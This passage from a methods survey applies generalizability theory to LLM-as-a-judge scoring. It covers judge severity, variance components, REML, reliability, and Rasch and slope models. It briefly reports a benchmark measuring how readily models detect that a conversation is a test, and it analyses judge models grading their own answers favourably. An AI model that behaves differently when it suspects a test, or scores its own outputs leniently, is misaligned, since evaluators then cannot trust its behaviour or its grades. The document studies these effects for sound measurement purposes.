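The interval from 0.08 to 3.3 makes sense only if the judges represent a larger pool, which makes them a random facet. A facet is fixed when its conditions are the only ones of interest, as when a benchmark will always use the same three judges.

Zhu and colleagues treat their judges as fixed, because a judge's tendencies persist from one grading to the next. If an evaluator draws K of the five judges, the error from that choice has the variance:

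σ²(judge) ÷ K × (5 − K) ÷ (5 − 1)

Using one judge leaves the full judge variance, and averaging over all five leaves no judge error, because these five are the only judges of interest. If they were instead a random sample from a larger population, averaging over all five would still leave a fifth of the judge variance, since judges outside the sample might have graded differently.

Treating the judges as fixed rather than random also changes the reliability of the ranking. The model-by-judge interaction counts as error when the judges are random, but with a fixed panel it is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, which is how well each model does with these particular judges. In the 5×5 data, the variance between models becomes 0.435 + 0.326 ÷ 5 = 0.50, and the only remaining error comes from the questions and answers. The generalizability coefficient for the five-judge average therefore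 rises from 0.87 to about 0.98 with the same scores. In NCME's example of a writing test, the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 when the examiner treats the writing prompts as fixed.

Researchers disagree on whether to treat language model judges as fixed or random. Messing treats them as fixed because people choose judges deliberately and usually don't want to generalise to a population of models. His standard error formula still includes a term for the spread between judges. As he notes, this makes his intervals too wide when the target is a fixed panel, and 95% intervals then contain the correct value 99 to 100% of the time. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), in which models from seven providers scored the same material, treats the seven as draws from a broader population.

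Whether to treat judges as fixed or random should depend on the claim. Fixed judges are enough to support "Qwen averages 7.13 with these five judges". To claim that "Qwen is weaker than Llama, whichever capable model grades them", an evaluator needs to treat judges as random and describe the pool, because the result depends on which judges are in it. Anand calculated the generalizability coefficient that a single judge could reach on MT-Bench with unlimited questions. It was 0.600 when his pool included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate served by another route, and 0.798 when it contained only the six current judges. Nobody draws judges at random from a list, so the random model is always an approximation. But an evaluator who says that one model is better, without limiting the claim to the judges used, is generalizing to other judges and leaving out the error bar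 for doing so.

### One score or the mean of 80 questions

Zhu and colleagues' own decomposition, made separately for each candidate model, answers a different question from the 5×5 calculation. For one model, the equation is:

score = the model's mean + task + answer + judge + residual

The task term shows how much easier or harder a question is for this model, and the answer term how much one of its ten answers to the question differs from the others. The residual contains every interaction and the judge's noise. If one judge grades one answer to each of 80 questions, the variance of the model's average is:

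σ²(judge) + [σ²(task) + σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)] ÷ 80

The judge therefore accounts for a very different share of the variance in a single score than in the benchmark result. The last two columns below are calculated from the published components.

| Candidate model | Task | Answer | Judge | Residual | Judge's share, one score | Judge's share, 80-task mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 | 22% | 96% |
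| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 | 18% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 | 21% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 | 29% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 | 26% | 97% |

For Qwen, the judge contributes 0.947 to a total variance of 4.229 for one score and 0.988 for the 80-task mean. The standard error of that mean is 0.99 points if the analyst includes the judge's variance and 0.20 if the analyst leaves it out.

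Both percentages are correct. The choice of judge accounts for 22% of the variance in a single Qwen score picked at random, and for 96% of the variance in the leaderboard score. Two reports using the same data could therefore describe judges as a minor source of variance or as nearly the only one.

The 31% from the 5×5 table measures something else again. Its total includes the differences between models, and its judge component contains only general severity. The per-model judge figures include the interaction as well, so they should correspond to the two components combined. The numbers bear this out. The five per-model judge variances average 0.530. In the 5×5 calculation, the two components add up to 0.665, and four fifths of that is 0.532. (The factor of four fifths arises because Zhu and colleagues treat the five judges as the whole panel and divide by five where a sample estimate divides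 by four.)

### Negative estimates

Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative number, even though a variance can't be negative. For example, the top three candidates on MT-Bench have means of 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61, which give a mean square of only 0.027. The estimated variance between them would be negative if their remainder were larger than that, and the remainder for all five models was twelve times as large. A negative estimate means that the models differ less than we would expect from the judges' quirks alone, so the data contain no evidence of a real difference between them.

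Both NCME and Zhu and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting negative estimates to zero. This convention produced the zeros for Gemini and Claude in the table above.

A negative value can arise by chance, but Zhu and colleagues' estimator of the answer variance is also biased downward. It subtracts the residual mean square from the mean square between answers and divides by five. The residual includes any tendency of a judge to grade certain questions more harshly. The mean square between answers doesn't, because it compares answers to the same question graded by the same judges. The estimate is therefore too low by a fifth of the judge-by-task component. If half of Gemini's residual of 0.661 came from such tendencies, an answer variance of up to 0.066 would appear as zero. That is nearly as large as the 0.076 reported for GPT-5.2. An analyst can avoid this bias by giving judge-by-task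 its own term, which a fully crossed design with several answers per task allows.

### Missing scores, REML and the bootstrap

The mean-square formulas require a complete table. If some judges skipped some answers, a model's average depends on which judges happened to grade it, and the subtractions no longer remove the right amounts. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) still works. It searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable, while allowing for the fixed effects it estimates from the same data. It assumes that no score is missing because of the value it would have had. REML can't return a negative variance. In a complete and balanced design it gives the same answer as the mean squares, as *Same Text, Different Numbers* points out, unless one of the mean-square estimates is negative.

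The function `lmer` in the R package lme4 fits such models, and both NCME and Messing use it. With one grading per cell, the full model reads:

`score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|task) + (1|judge) + (1|model:task) + (1|model:judge) + (1|judge:task)`

Each bracketed term corresponds to one variance component, and the residual variance that `lmer` reports is the seventh. Replacing `(1|judge)` with `judge` treats judges as a fixed effect.

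Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter recommends deciding whether to include a term in the model by asking whether it changes the conclusion. The chapter warns that the standard likelihood-ratio test is misleading for testing whether a variance component is zero, because zero is the lowest value a variance can take. An interaction that lowers the reliability of a ranking from 0.9 to 0.6 should be included, but one that is statistically significant and leaves the ranking and its reliability unchanged should be left out.

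Many analysts compute intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on many artificial data sets. The uncertainty an interval covers depends on how the analyst creates those data sets. Zhu and colleagues resampled their 80 questions 2,000 times, so their intervals show how the components might change with other questions. Every sample includes the same five judges, so the intervals exclude the uncertainty that produced the range from 0.08 to 3.3.

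Resampling the models or judges would address that uncertainty, but it works badly when there are very few of them. If we draw five models from five with replacement, all five appear in only 4% of draws, and the variance between the drawn models' averages is on average a fifth too small. Anand used a parametric bootstrap, which uses the estimated components to simulate complete new tables with new models and judges. It handles small numbers better but relies on the statistical model being right, including the assumption that every judge is an independent draw.

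### Yes/no verdicts and short scales

Many judges return a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score, such as whether an answer is safe. The analyst can code the verdicts as 1 and 0 and use the formulas above, but the same difference in severity then looks larger or smaller depending on how often the judges say yes. Suppose a lenient judge's odds of saying yes are 2.7 times those of a strict judge. On borderline answers, the strict judge might pass 50% and the lenient one 73%. On answers that are nearly always fine, they might pass 94% and 97.7%. The gap is 23 points on the borderline answers and less than 4 on the others, and a linear model treats that difference as an interaction between judge and task.

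The logit scale removes this artefact. The logit of a probability p is the log of the odds, log[p ÷ (1 − p)], and on this scale the two judges are exactly one unit apart in both cases. Stanford AIMS Lab defines the variance components for right/wrong answers on the logit scale, where independent effects add without distortion.

The two scales also handle chance differently. A verdict that is yes with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a borderline case and 0.056 when p is 0.94. On the linear scale, this randomness is part of the remainder, often a large part. On the logit scale, the components describe the underlying probabilities, so the analyst must decide whether to add a term for the randomness of the verdict. A common convention adds π² ÷ 3, about 3.29. Variance shares are therefore not comparable between the two scales, or between logit analyses with and without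 that constant.

Messing checked how much the choice matters in practice by analysing MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, on both scales. Differences between questions were the largest source of variance on both, accounting for 72.2% in the linear analysis (a further 7.7% lay between subject categories) and 71.4% with a logit link. The share for prompt wording more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.1%. Accuracy on that exam was around 84 or 85%. The distortion could be greater in his analysis of safety verdicts, where 94% of the answers counted as safe, because that is closer to the top of the scale.

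Scores from 1 to 10 have a milder version of the same problem. When Gemini 3 Flash gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 9.62, it has little room to score a better answer higher. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model treats a bounded scale with ordered steps as continuous and unbounded. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this simplification usually defensible when the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced steps. The alternative is a cumulative-link model, which assumes a continuous quality behind the scores and estimates the thresholds at which a judge moves from one score to the next.

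### Software

| Software | Use | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| lme4 in R, function `lmer` | All seven components by REML, with gaps in the data, and with fixed or random judges | Assumes a continuous score |
| lme4 in R, function `glmer` | Yes/no verdicts on the logit scale | Slower, and often unstable with few judges |
| ordinal in R, function `clmm` | Scores with a few ordered steps | Slow with many tasks and interactions |
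| GENOVA | Mean-square estimates and projections for classical designs | Needs complete, balanced data |
| torch_measure in Python | Mean-square estimates, bootstrap intervals and projections | Two-way designs only, no REML |

The last of these is the only one written for AI evaluation data. According to AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), it requires columns for subjects, items and repeated trials, and it stops with an error if any combination is missing. It has no separate column for judges. A user can enter the judges as items, which is enough for a table like the 5×5 one, but a full analysis of models, tasks and judges requires lme4.

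With one value in each cell, torch_measure assigns the whole remainder to the interaction and reports the residual as zero. For the 5×5 means, it would return 0.435, 0.339, 0.326 and 0. It flags the zero as not identifiable, but a user who overlooks the flag could mistake the zero for proof that the judges are perfectly consistent.

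## How large the judge's share is, and why studies disagree

Published estimates of the judge's share of score variance range from 0.2% to more than 40%. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the judges graded and in which variance terms the researchers attributed to the judge.

### An exam and a safety test

The lowest estimate comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), which tested whether inexpensive models can grade open-ended exam answers. Lin took 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, ranging from mathematics problems to essays. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered all of them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. These six configurations then graded every answer three times, using rubrics that a stronger model had extracted from the published exam papers.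 Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric where the examiners publish one.

Two extra answer sheets anchored the scale. A blank sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and a sheet of official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks on the 16 questions that have official answers. Lin left both sheets out of the variance analysis because they are so easy to tell apart that they would inflate any measure of agreement. Among the remaining 144 answers, all written by models, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, the judge for 0.2% and the interaction between answer and judge for 4.3%.

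More reasoning effort raised the scores a model earned as a writer by up to 0.143 of full marks, but changed the scores it gave as a judge by no more than 0.006. Six configurations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same scores as the cheaper judges.

Messing found nearly the opposite on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models answered 36 prompts on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm, which left 141 prompt-response pairs, or items, after he dropped three refusals. Three judges marked each item as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, eight times each, for a total of 50,760 verdicts. The item-by-judge interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance and the wording of the instructions for about 4%. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the interaction stayed between 33% and 45%, so a single unusual judge doesn't explain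 it.

### Severity, reactions to particular texts, and noise

Lin's 0.2% and Messing's 43.9% measure different things. Lin's figure is the share due to the judges' general severity. Messing's is the share due to judges reacting differently to particular responses, and his total excludes severity because he treats the judges as fixed. The closest counterpart in Lin's results is the 4.3% interaction, which makes the gap about tenfold rather than two-hundredfold.

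Judges' severity and their reactions to particular texts can both account for a large share of the variance in the same data. In a pre-registered study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. Students wrote the essays, so the study has no candidate models. Differences between the essays accounted for 56.7% of the variance, the judges' severity for 16.7%, and their reactions to particular essays for 14.3%.

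On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below. All 12 judges' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. An evaluator who checked only these correlations would have missed the difference in leniency, because correlation doesn't depend on how high or low a judge scores on average.

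Trained human raters seem to differ far less in severity than judges do. Sunkavalli used a set of English school essays that two trained people had each scored. The two human averages were about 1% of the scale apart, while the averages of 11 judges spread over 15% to 33% of it. A group of 11 will naturally spread more widely than a pair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

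In other data, the judges barely differ in severity but disagree widely about particular texts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analyzes scores that two trained people and seven language models gave to 120 Chinese texts. Thirty university students each wrote two stories and two emails, following the format of the AP Chinese exam. In shares calculated from the published variance components for the stories, differences in the models' severity account for only 4% of the variance, while everything else that involves the rater, including noise, accounts for 46%. The corresponding figures for the human raters are 13% and 18%.

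The models differed less in severity than the people did, but they ranked the students less consistently. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.71 for the models and 0.81 for the people. The models are now old (the newest include Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and two people are too few to show how much human raters vary in general.

Noise between repeated gradings is a separate quantity. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. Yagubyan reports that 55.3% of the variance lay between questions and attributes the other 44.7%, which lay within questions, to chance. That 44.7% probably also includes differences between the judges, or between the two answers to a question, because the study's reliability coefficients imply that noise made up a smaller share of each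 judge's variance, about 42% for one and 23% for the other.

Noise also varies between judges and between the qualities they rate. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had four models score 18 simulated counselling sessions three times on five qualities, such as empathy. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 across judges and qualities, so noise accounted for 4% to 67% of the variance.

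The judge's share can also be large when the score has nothing to do with quality. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can tell test conversations from real use. Six models judged real coding conversations in which one of the same six had been the assistant. The judge accounted for 27.1% of the variance (η²), and the model that had produced the conversation accounted for 11.3%. Some judges therefore suspect a test much more readily than others, but this does not show how much they would differ in grading an answer.

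| Study | What the judges scored | Judge's severity | Judge's reactions to particular texts | Noise between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | 144 model answers to exam questions | 0.2% | 4.3% | Reduced by averaging three gradings |
| Messing | 141 model responses, safe or unsafe | Not in the total | 43.9% | Part of the residual |
| Sunkavalli | 977 student essays | 16.7% | 15.3%, including 1.0% for essay topics | 7.8% |
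| Song and colleagues, AI raters | 60 student stories | 4% | 46%, including noise | Not separate |
| Song and colleagues, AI raters | 60 student emails | 0% | 44%, including noise | Not separate |
| Li and colleagues | Conversations, test or real use | 27.1% | 3.2%, by generating model only | Part of a residual of 58.5% |
| Yagubyan | 58 model answers | Not separate | Not separate | 44.7%, probably with other differences |

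### What an answer key changes

An official answer reduces disagreement because a judge can compare a text with it instead of working out what a good answer would be. Lin tested this on the 12 questions with the most detailed rubrics, using the same answers and judges. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single scores that comes from real differences between answers. The ICC equals the dependability coefficient for one judge, with answers in place of models.

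Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and practically the same, 0.888, when Lin removed the criteria and point levels but kept the official answer. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks.

The effect depended on whether the judge could find the answer without help. On the mathematics question and one of the civics questions, the judges' scores for the six writers were spread as widely without any guidance as with the full rubric. On questions where a judge had to rely on the key, the spread shrank to between 30% and 36% of its earlier width. Without the key, reasoning effort also began to matter. The low-effort Luna judge's scores differed from the full-rubric scores by 0.143 on average, and the high-effort judge's by 0.114.

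This experiment used only 12 questions, three of which had no official answer to remove, and the judges graded each answer once per condition. But the result fits the early finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong mathematics answers when it had a reference solution.

It also fits the essay studies. Sunkavalli's judges had the five official ENEM criteria, and Song and colleagues' judges had the exam's scoring guidelines and sample texts at several score levels. Neither set of judges had an answer key, because an essay has no single correct answer. The terms involving the judge made up between a third and a half of the variance. AILuminate has no key either, and most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate. Messing suggests that judges may generally disagree more where the construct is ambiguous, but adds that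 broader evidence is needed to confirm this.

### When the answers are all about equally good

When answers are closer in quality, a reliability coefficient can fall even if the judges disagree no more than before, because the same amount of disagreement makes up a larger share of a smaller total variation in scores. Lin's data show this effect. Lin divided the 24 questions into four groups of six by how much scoring guidance the examiners publish.

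| Published guidance | Reliability (ICC) | Gap between highest and lowest judge | Standard deviation of the answers' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or an official answer only | 0.466 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| One criterion, two levels | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.276 |
| One criterion, three or more levels | 0.953 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Two or more criteria | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.233 |

Reliability is only 0.466 in the group without a published rubric because the spread of the answers was about a fifth as wide as in the two groups with detailed rubrics. The third column shows that judges disagreed slightly less in this group than in those two, so the low reliability is not evidence that judges disagree more when they have no rubric.

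A rough calculation shows that this is enough to explain the drop. Suppose disagreement between judges adds a variance of 0.002 in every group. The answers without a rubric have a variance of 0.043², or about 0.0018, so reliability should be 0.0018 ÷ (0.0018 + 0.002) = 0.47. The answers with one criterion and several levels have a variance of 0.221², or about 0.049, so reliability should be 0.049 ÷ (0.049 + 0.002) = 0.96. Both results are very close to the published values.

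The narrow spread may have little to do with the missing rubric, since most of the questions in that group ask for free-form writing. The six writers' essays also scored within 0.04 of one another when the judges had a 26-level rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Deciding between these explanations would require human graders, and Lin had none.

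The same effect helps to explain Messing's result, because 94% of the verdicts on AILuminate were "safe". Suppose three judges read 100 responses. All three call 94 of them safe, and on each of the other six, one judge says "unsafe" and two say "safe". Disagreement then accounts for 68% of the variance in verdicts. Now add 94 responses that all three judges call unsafe. The judges still disagree about the same six responses, but this disagreement now accounts for less than 3% of the variance, because most of the variance is between the obviously safe responses and the obviously unsafe ones.

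Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The variance within questions was 0.359, or a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the answers had varied enough for their scores to have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same 0.359 would have been about 8% of the total variance instead of 44.7%. Yagubyan calls this choice a stress test and expects judges to be more consistent when the difference in quality is obvious.

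Sunkavalli's shares also depend on the sample, since the essay selection was stratified by human score. An evaluator can't apply a share from any of these studies to answers with a different range of quality. The variances themselves, or the disagreement in points, are a better guide.

### Scale, settings and the choice of panel

The judge's share can double when the same data are analyzed on a different scale. Messing's 43.9% comes from a linear analysis of the safe/unsafe verdicts. On the logit scale, the same interaction accounts for 87%. The share also depends on whether it refers to a single score or to an average over many tasks, as the figures from Zhu and colleagues showed.

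The choice of judges matters too. Lin's main panel consisted of two recent, capable models, each run at three effort levels. This panel could show whether effort affects judging, but it provides much less evidence about how much judges from different developers vary. Even the check with more expensive judges used models from the same two developers.

More capable judges do not always agree more closely. Messing suspected that his trio disagreed because it mixed stronger and weaker models, so he repeated the analysis with other panels. The item-by-judge interaction was 23.8% for his original trio, 28.3% for three open-weight models, and 60.6% for three leading closed models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The original trio's figure was 43.9% in the main analysis, so the exact percentages are not stable.

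A study cannot separate out the variance caused by something it keeps constant. Lin used one set of grading instructions, while Messing varied both wording and temperature. With only one wording, a judge's measured severity includes its reaction to that wording. Sunkavalli rewrote the instructions to see how much this matters. In Portuguese, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. In English the correlation was 0.56, so a judge that was harsh under one wording was often not especially harsh under the other.

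Noise also depends on settings. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7 and repeated some gradings at zero. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats came from the temperature setting, while average severity changed by less than 10 points out of 1000.

### Versions of the same judge

Evaluators often name a judge by its model family, but two versions of the same family can grade very differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions on the same ENEM essays. In all five pairs, grades shifted by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

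| Change of version | Change in average score (scale 0–1000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Changing the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowers scores by 133 points, more than half of the 219-point range between the most lenient and the harshest judge in the panel. If a leaderboard's operators made this change without regrading older entries, new models would score lower than equally good models graded earlier.

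In four of the five pairs, the judge's agreement with human scores clearly changed along with its severity, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that agreement would stay the same. An evaluator who monitored agreement would therefore have had some warning, but agreement doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so the shifts may reflect changes in the platform's software as well as in the models. Partway through the study, Sonnet 4's provider classed it as a legacy model and closed off access, so it graded the Portuguese essays but not the English ones.

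### "Answer" and "item" are not the candidate model

Lin's 95.6% for the answer does not mean that differences between candidate models explain nearly all the variance. Each answer comes from one model and one question, so its component combines three sources:

σ²(answer) = σ²(model) + σ²(task) + σ²(model × task)

The interaction with the judge is also a combination:

σ²(answer × judge) = σ²(model × judge) + σ²(judge × task) + σ²(model × judge × task)

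Lin's published averages allow a rough estimate of the model's share of the variance. The six writers' average scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934, with a variance of about 0.002. The variance among all 144 answers was at least 0.045, based on the spread within the four groups of questions. Differences between the writers' averages account for about 4% of that variance at most. The rest of the 95.6% reflects how hard the questions were and which writers did well on which questions. Even so, differences in the judges' severity account for only roughly a twentieth as much variance as differences between the writers' averages.

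The 4.3% interaction is more concerning, because it is about as large as the differences between the writers. If all of it were model-by-judge interaction, one judge's ranking of the six writers would have a generalizability coefficient of only about 0.5, however many questions the exam had. If it came from judges' reactions to individual answers, averaging over 24 questions would reduce it to about 0.2%, too little to have much effect on the ranking.

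The averages for the two model families suggest the second case is closer to the truth. The Luna judges scored Sonnet's answers 0.012 higher than Luna's, and the Sonnet judges scored them 0.003 higher, so the two groups of judges almost agreed. A full analysis would need separate terms for model and question. Lin's public score table records both, so this analysis is possible.

Messing's items combine the prompt and the candidate model in the same way, so his 43.9% would include both a judge's tendency to excuse one of the four models and a disagreement about how strictly to treat, say, questions about self-harm. Messing acknowledges that his analysis does not model interactions between the candidate model and the judge. Readers therefore can't tell from the 43.9% whether changing the judge would change which model looks safest.

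Li and colleagues estimated a model-by-judge interaction of 3.2%. Their estimate of the model effect does not separate the model from its users, because each model's conversations came from different users with different tasks. To separate them, they kept only the user's first message from each conversation. When judges also saw the original model's first response, the conversation's source accounted for 2.8% of the variance. When each judge wrote its own response instead, the share fell to 1.0%. Most of the effect in this test therefore came from how the models had responded, and the rest from what their users had asked.

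## Telling favouritism from harshness and from differences in scale use

The model-by-judge interaction shows which judges score which models higher or lower than the averages predict, but it doesn't show why. In the invented table, where Model A's lead is larger under Judge 1 than under Judge 2, Judge 1 may favour Model A, or it may use more of the scale. To find out which, an analyst needs to remove differences in severity and scale use, then check whether any preference for particular models is left.

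### Severity on a common scale

Educational testers often estimate severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply it to language models that rated summaries from 1 to 5 on criteria such as coherence and factual consistency. Their equation is:

log [P(score c + 1) ÷ P(score c)] = quality of the summary − severity of the judge − difficulty of the criterion − threshold c

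The left side compares two neighbouring scores, such as a 4 and a 3. Every term on the right is in logits, so one extra logit of severity divides a judge's odds of giving the higher score by about 2.7. The thresholds allow some steps on the scale to be harder than others, whereas subtracting averages treats every step as equal.

The equation has no term for a particular judge's reaction to a particular summary. It therefore assumes that a judge is equally severe with every summary, and that all judges would place the summaries in the same order and at the same distances, except for chance variation. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) calls this requirement invariance. When the model fits the data poorly, analysts in the Rasch tradition treat this as a sign of a problem with the raters, the questions or the construct, rather than adding terms to improve the fit.

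Sachdeva and Boudol used the model to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. People wrote the comments, so the study has no candidate models. The human scale came from 11,143 people who had rated 50,070 social media comments with a ten-item questionnaire, which ran from disrespect to calls for genocide. They kept the comment and item values from the human data and estimated each language model's severity on that scale, where a severe rater is reluctant to mark a comment as hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

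The researchers then tested whether each model's severity was constant by adding a term for every combination of model and item, and 30 of these 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine models marked the general hate speech item more readily than their overall severity predicted, but most marked the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide less readily. In a similar analysis of the groups the comments targeted, 82 of 126 terms were significant. All nine models, for example, flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. A single severity value therefore describes these raters only on average. When judges grade language models, an analyst can replace the targeted group with the candidate model, and the extra term then measures the model-by-judge interaction in logits.

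Severity also depended on the prompt. Reversing the order of the questionnaire made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring responses. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of doing so fell by nearly half.

The thresholds for the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were also out of order, which means that some of the middle responses were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed closely on the violence item (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), so raters can agree without using the scale as its designers intended.

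Cong and colleagues' results show that a good fit doesn't establish accuracy either. Their 17 judges, all small open-weight models, rated 1,600 machine-written summaries that eight people had also rated. The judges' ratings separated the summaries more reliably than the human ratings did (0.948 versus 0.859, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.372. The rank correlation rose from 0.371 to 0.688 when the researchers kept only the seven largest judges and the three expert raters, so part of the disagreement came from weaker judges and non-expert raters.

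### A slope for each judge

The Rasch model allows judges to differ in severity but assumes that they all have the same discrimination, meaning that they place good and bad answers equally far apart. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, drop this assumption by giving each judge a slope:

position on the judge's scale = slope × (quality of the answer − severity of the judge)

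Cutpoints then convert this position into a score from 1 to 5. A judge with a slope of 2 places answers twice as far apart as a judge with a slope of 1, and a judge with a slope near 0 gives all answers similar scores.

Guerra and colleagues anchored their scale with answers they knew to be right or wrong. Four small open-weight judges scored these answers on questions from three benchmarks. The average scores for right and wrong answers were 3.30 points apart when the judges could see the official answer, and 1.59 points apart when they couldn't. This gap therefore depends on what the prompt contains as well as on the judge.

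An analyst who has only a table of averages can fit a simpler version:

score = judge's average + slope × (model's average − overall average) + remainder

A slope of 1 means the judge spreads the models' scores as widely as the panel does on average. In the invented table, Judge 1 has a slope of 1.67 and Judge 2 a slope of 0.33, and these slopes explain the whole model-by-judge interaction. This doesn't rule out favouritism, because with only two models a straight line always fits each judge's scores exactly. The method needs at least three candidate models, and preferably many more.

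The five models that graded one another in the study by Zhu and colleagues provide a small test. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 gave an average score of 7.55, and its own answers averaged about half a point above the overall mean. If judges differed only in severity, it would have given its own answers about 8.06. It gave them 8.67, an excess of 0.61. GPT-5.2 also spreads its scores widely, with a slope of 1.43. Accounting for this raises the predicted score to 8.27 and reduces the excess to 0.40. The table gives the same calculation for all five judges.

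| Judge | Score for its own answers | Excess, allowing for severity | Slope | Excess, allowing for severity and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.52 | 0.33 | 1.63 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 0.35 | 1.61 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.71 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 1.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

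When the calculation allows only for severity, all five judges seem to favour themselves, by 0.54 points on average. Most of this comes from differences in their slopes. GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini wrote the best answers and have steep slopes, so they give especially high scores to good models, including themselves. Llama and Qwen wrote the weakest answers and have flat slopes, so they hardly mark down weak models, including themselves. A judge with no favouritism would still show an excess of (slope − 1) × (its own average as a candidate − the overall average). This accounts for about 1.1 of Qwen's 1.15 points, because Qwen gives every model, including itself, about 8.

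The slopes account for about 93% of the interaction's sum of squares while using only 4 of its 16 degrees of freedom. The main exception is GPT-5.2's excess, which is visible in the raw scores. The other four judges all scored Gemini's answers higher than GPT-5.2's, by 0.11 to 0.19 points, while GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini's. Favouritism is a plausible explanation, but GPT-5.2's answers could also have a real strength that the other judges' scores don't reflect.

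The results differ on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations scored from 1 to 5. The average excess is 0.40 points when the calculation allows only for severity and 0.14 when it also allows for slopes. GPT-5.2's excess is 0.09, and Claude's is the largest at 0.43. Claude gave its own answers 4.84 and the next-best model's 3.39. Gemini also ranked Claude first, but by a smaller margin, 4.72 to 3.95. The judge with the clearest sign of self-preference is therefore different on each benchmark, so a correction calculated on one would be wrong for the other.

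These calculations use the panel's averages as the measure of quality, so they count any error the judges share as quality. The averages also include the scores that models gave themselves. Favouritism makes a strong model's slope steeper and a weak model's slope flatter, so the slope can hide part of the favouritism. Gemini's small excess on MT-Bench is hard to interpret because its score of 9.88 for its own answers left almost no room for a higher one.

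Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, warn against comparing slopes between judges that use different parts of the scale. If one judge gives scores from 1 to 5 and another only from 3 to 5, the second judge's data contain no information about the two lowest steps, so the two slopes describe different ranges. They estimate slopes only to compare versions of a prompt, and use the estimated quality of the answers to compare judges.

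### Dropping the scores that models give themselves

Leaving out self-grades to remove self-preference produces a misleading ranking on MT-Bench. With self-grades included, Gemini narrowly leads GPT-5.2 and Claude. Without them, GPT-5.2 leads with 8.73, followed by Claude with 8.64 and Gemini with 8.47.

Gemini's fall doesn't show that it led because it favoured itself. Each model now has a different panel of judges, as in the round robin by Margalit and colleagues. Gemini's panel lacks the most lenient of the five judges, and GPT-5.2's lacks the harshest.

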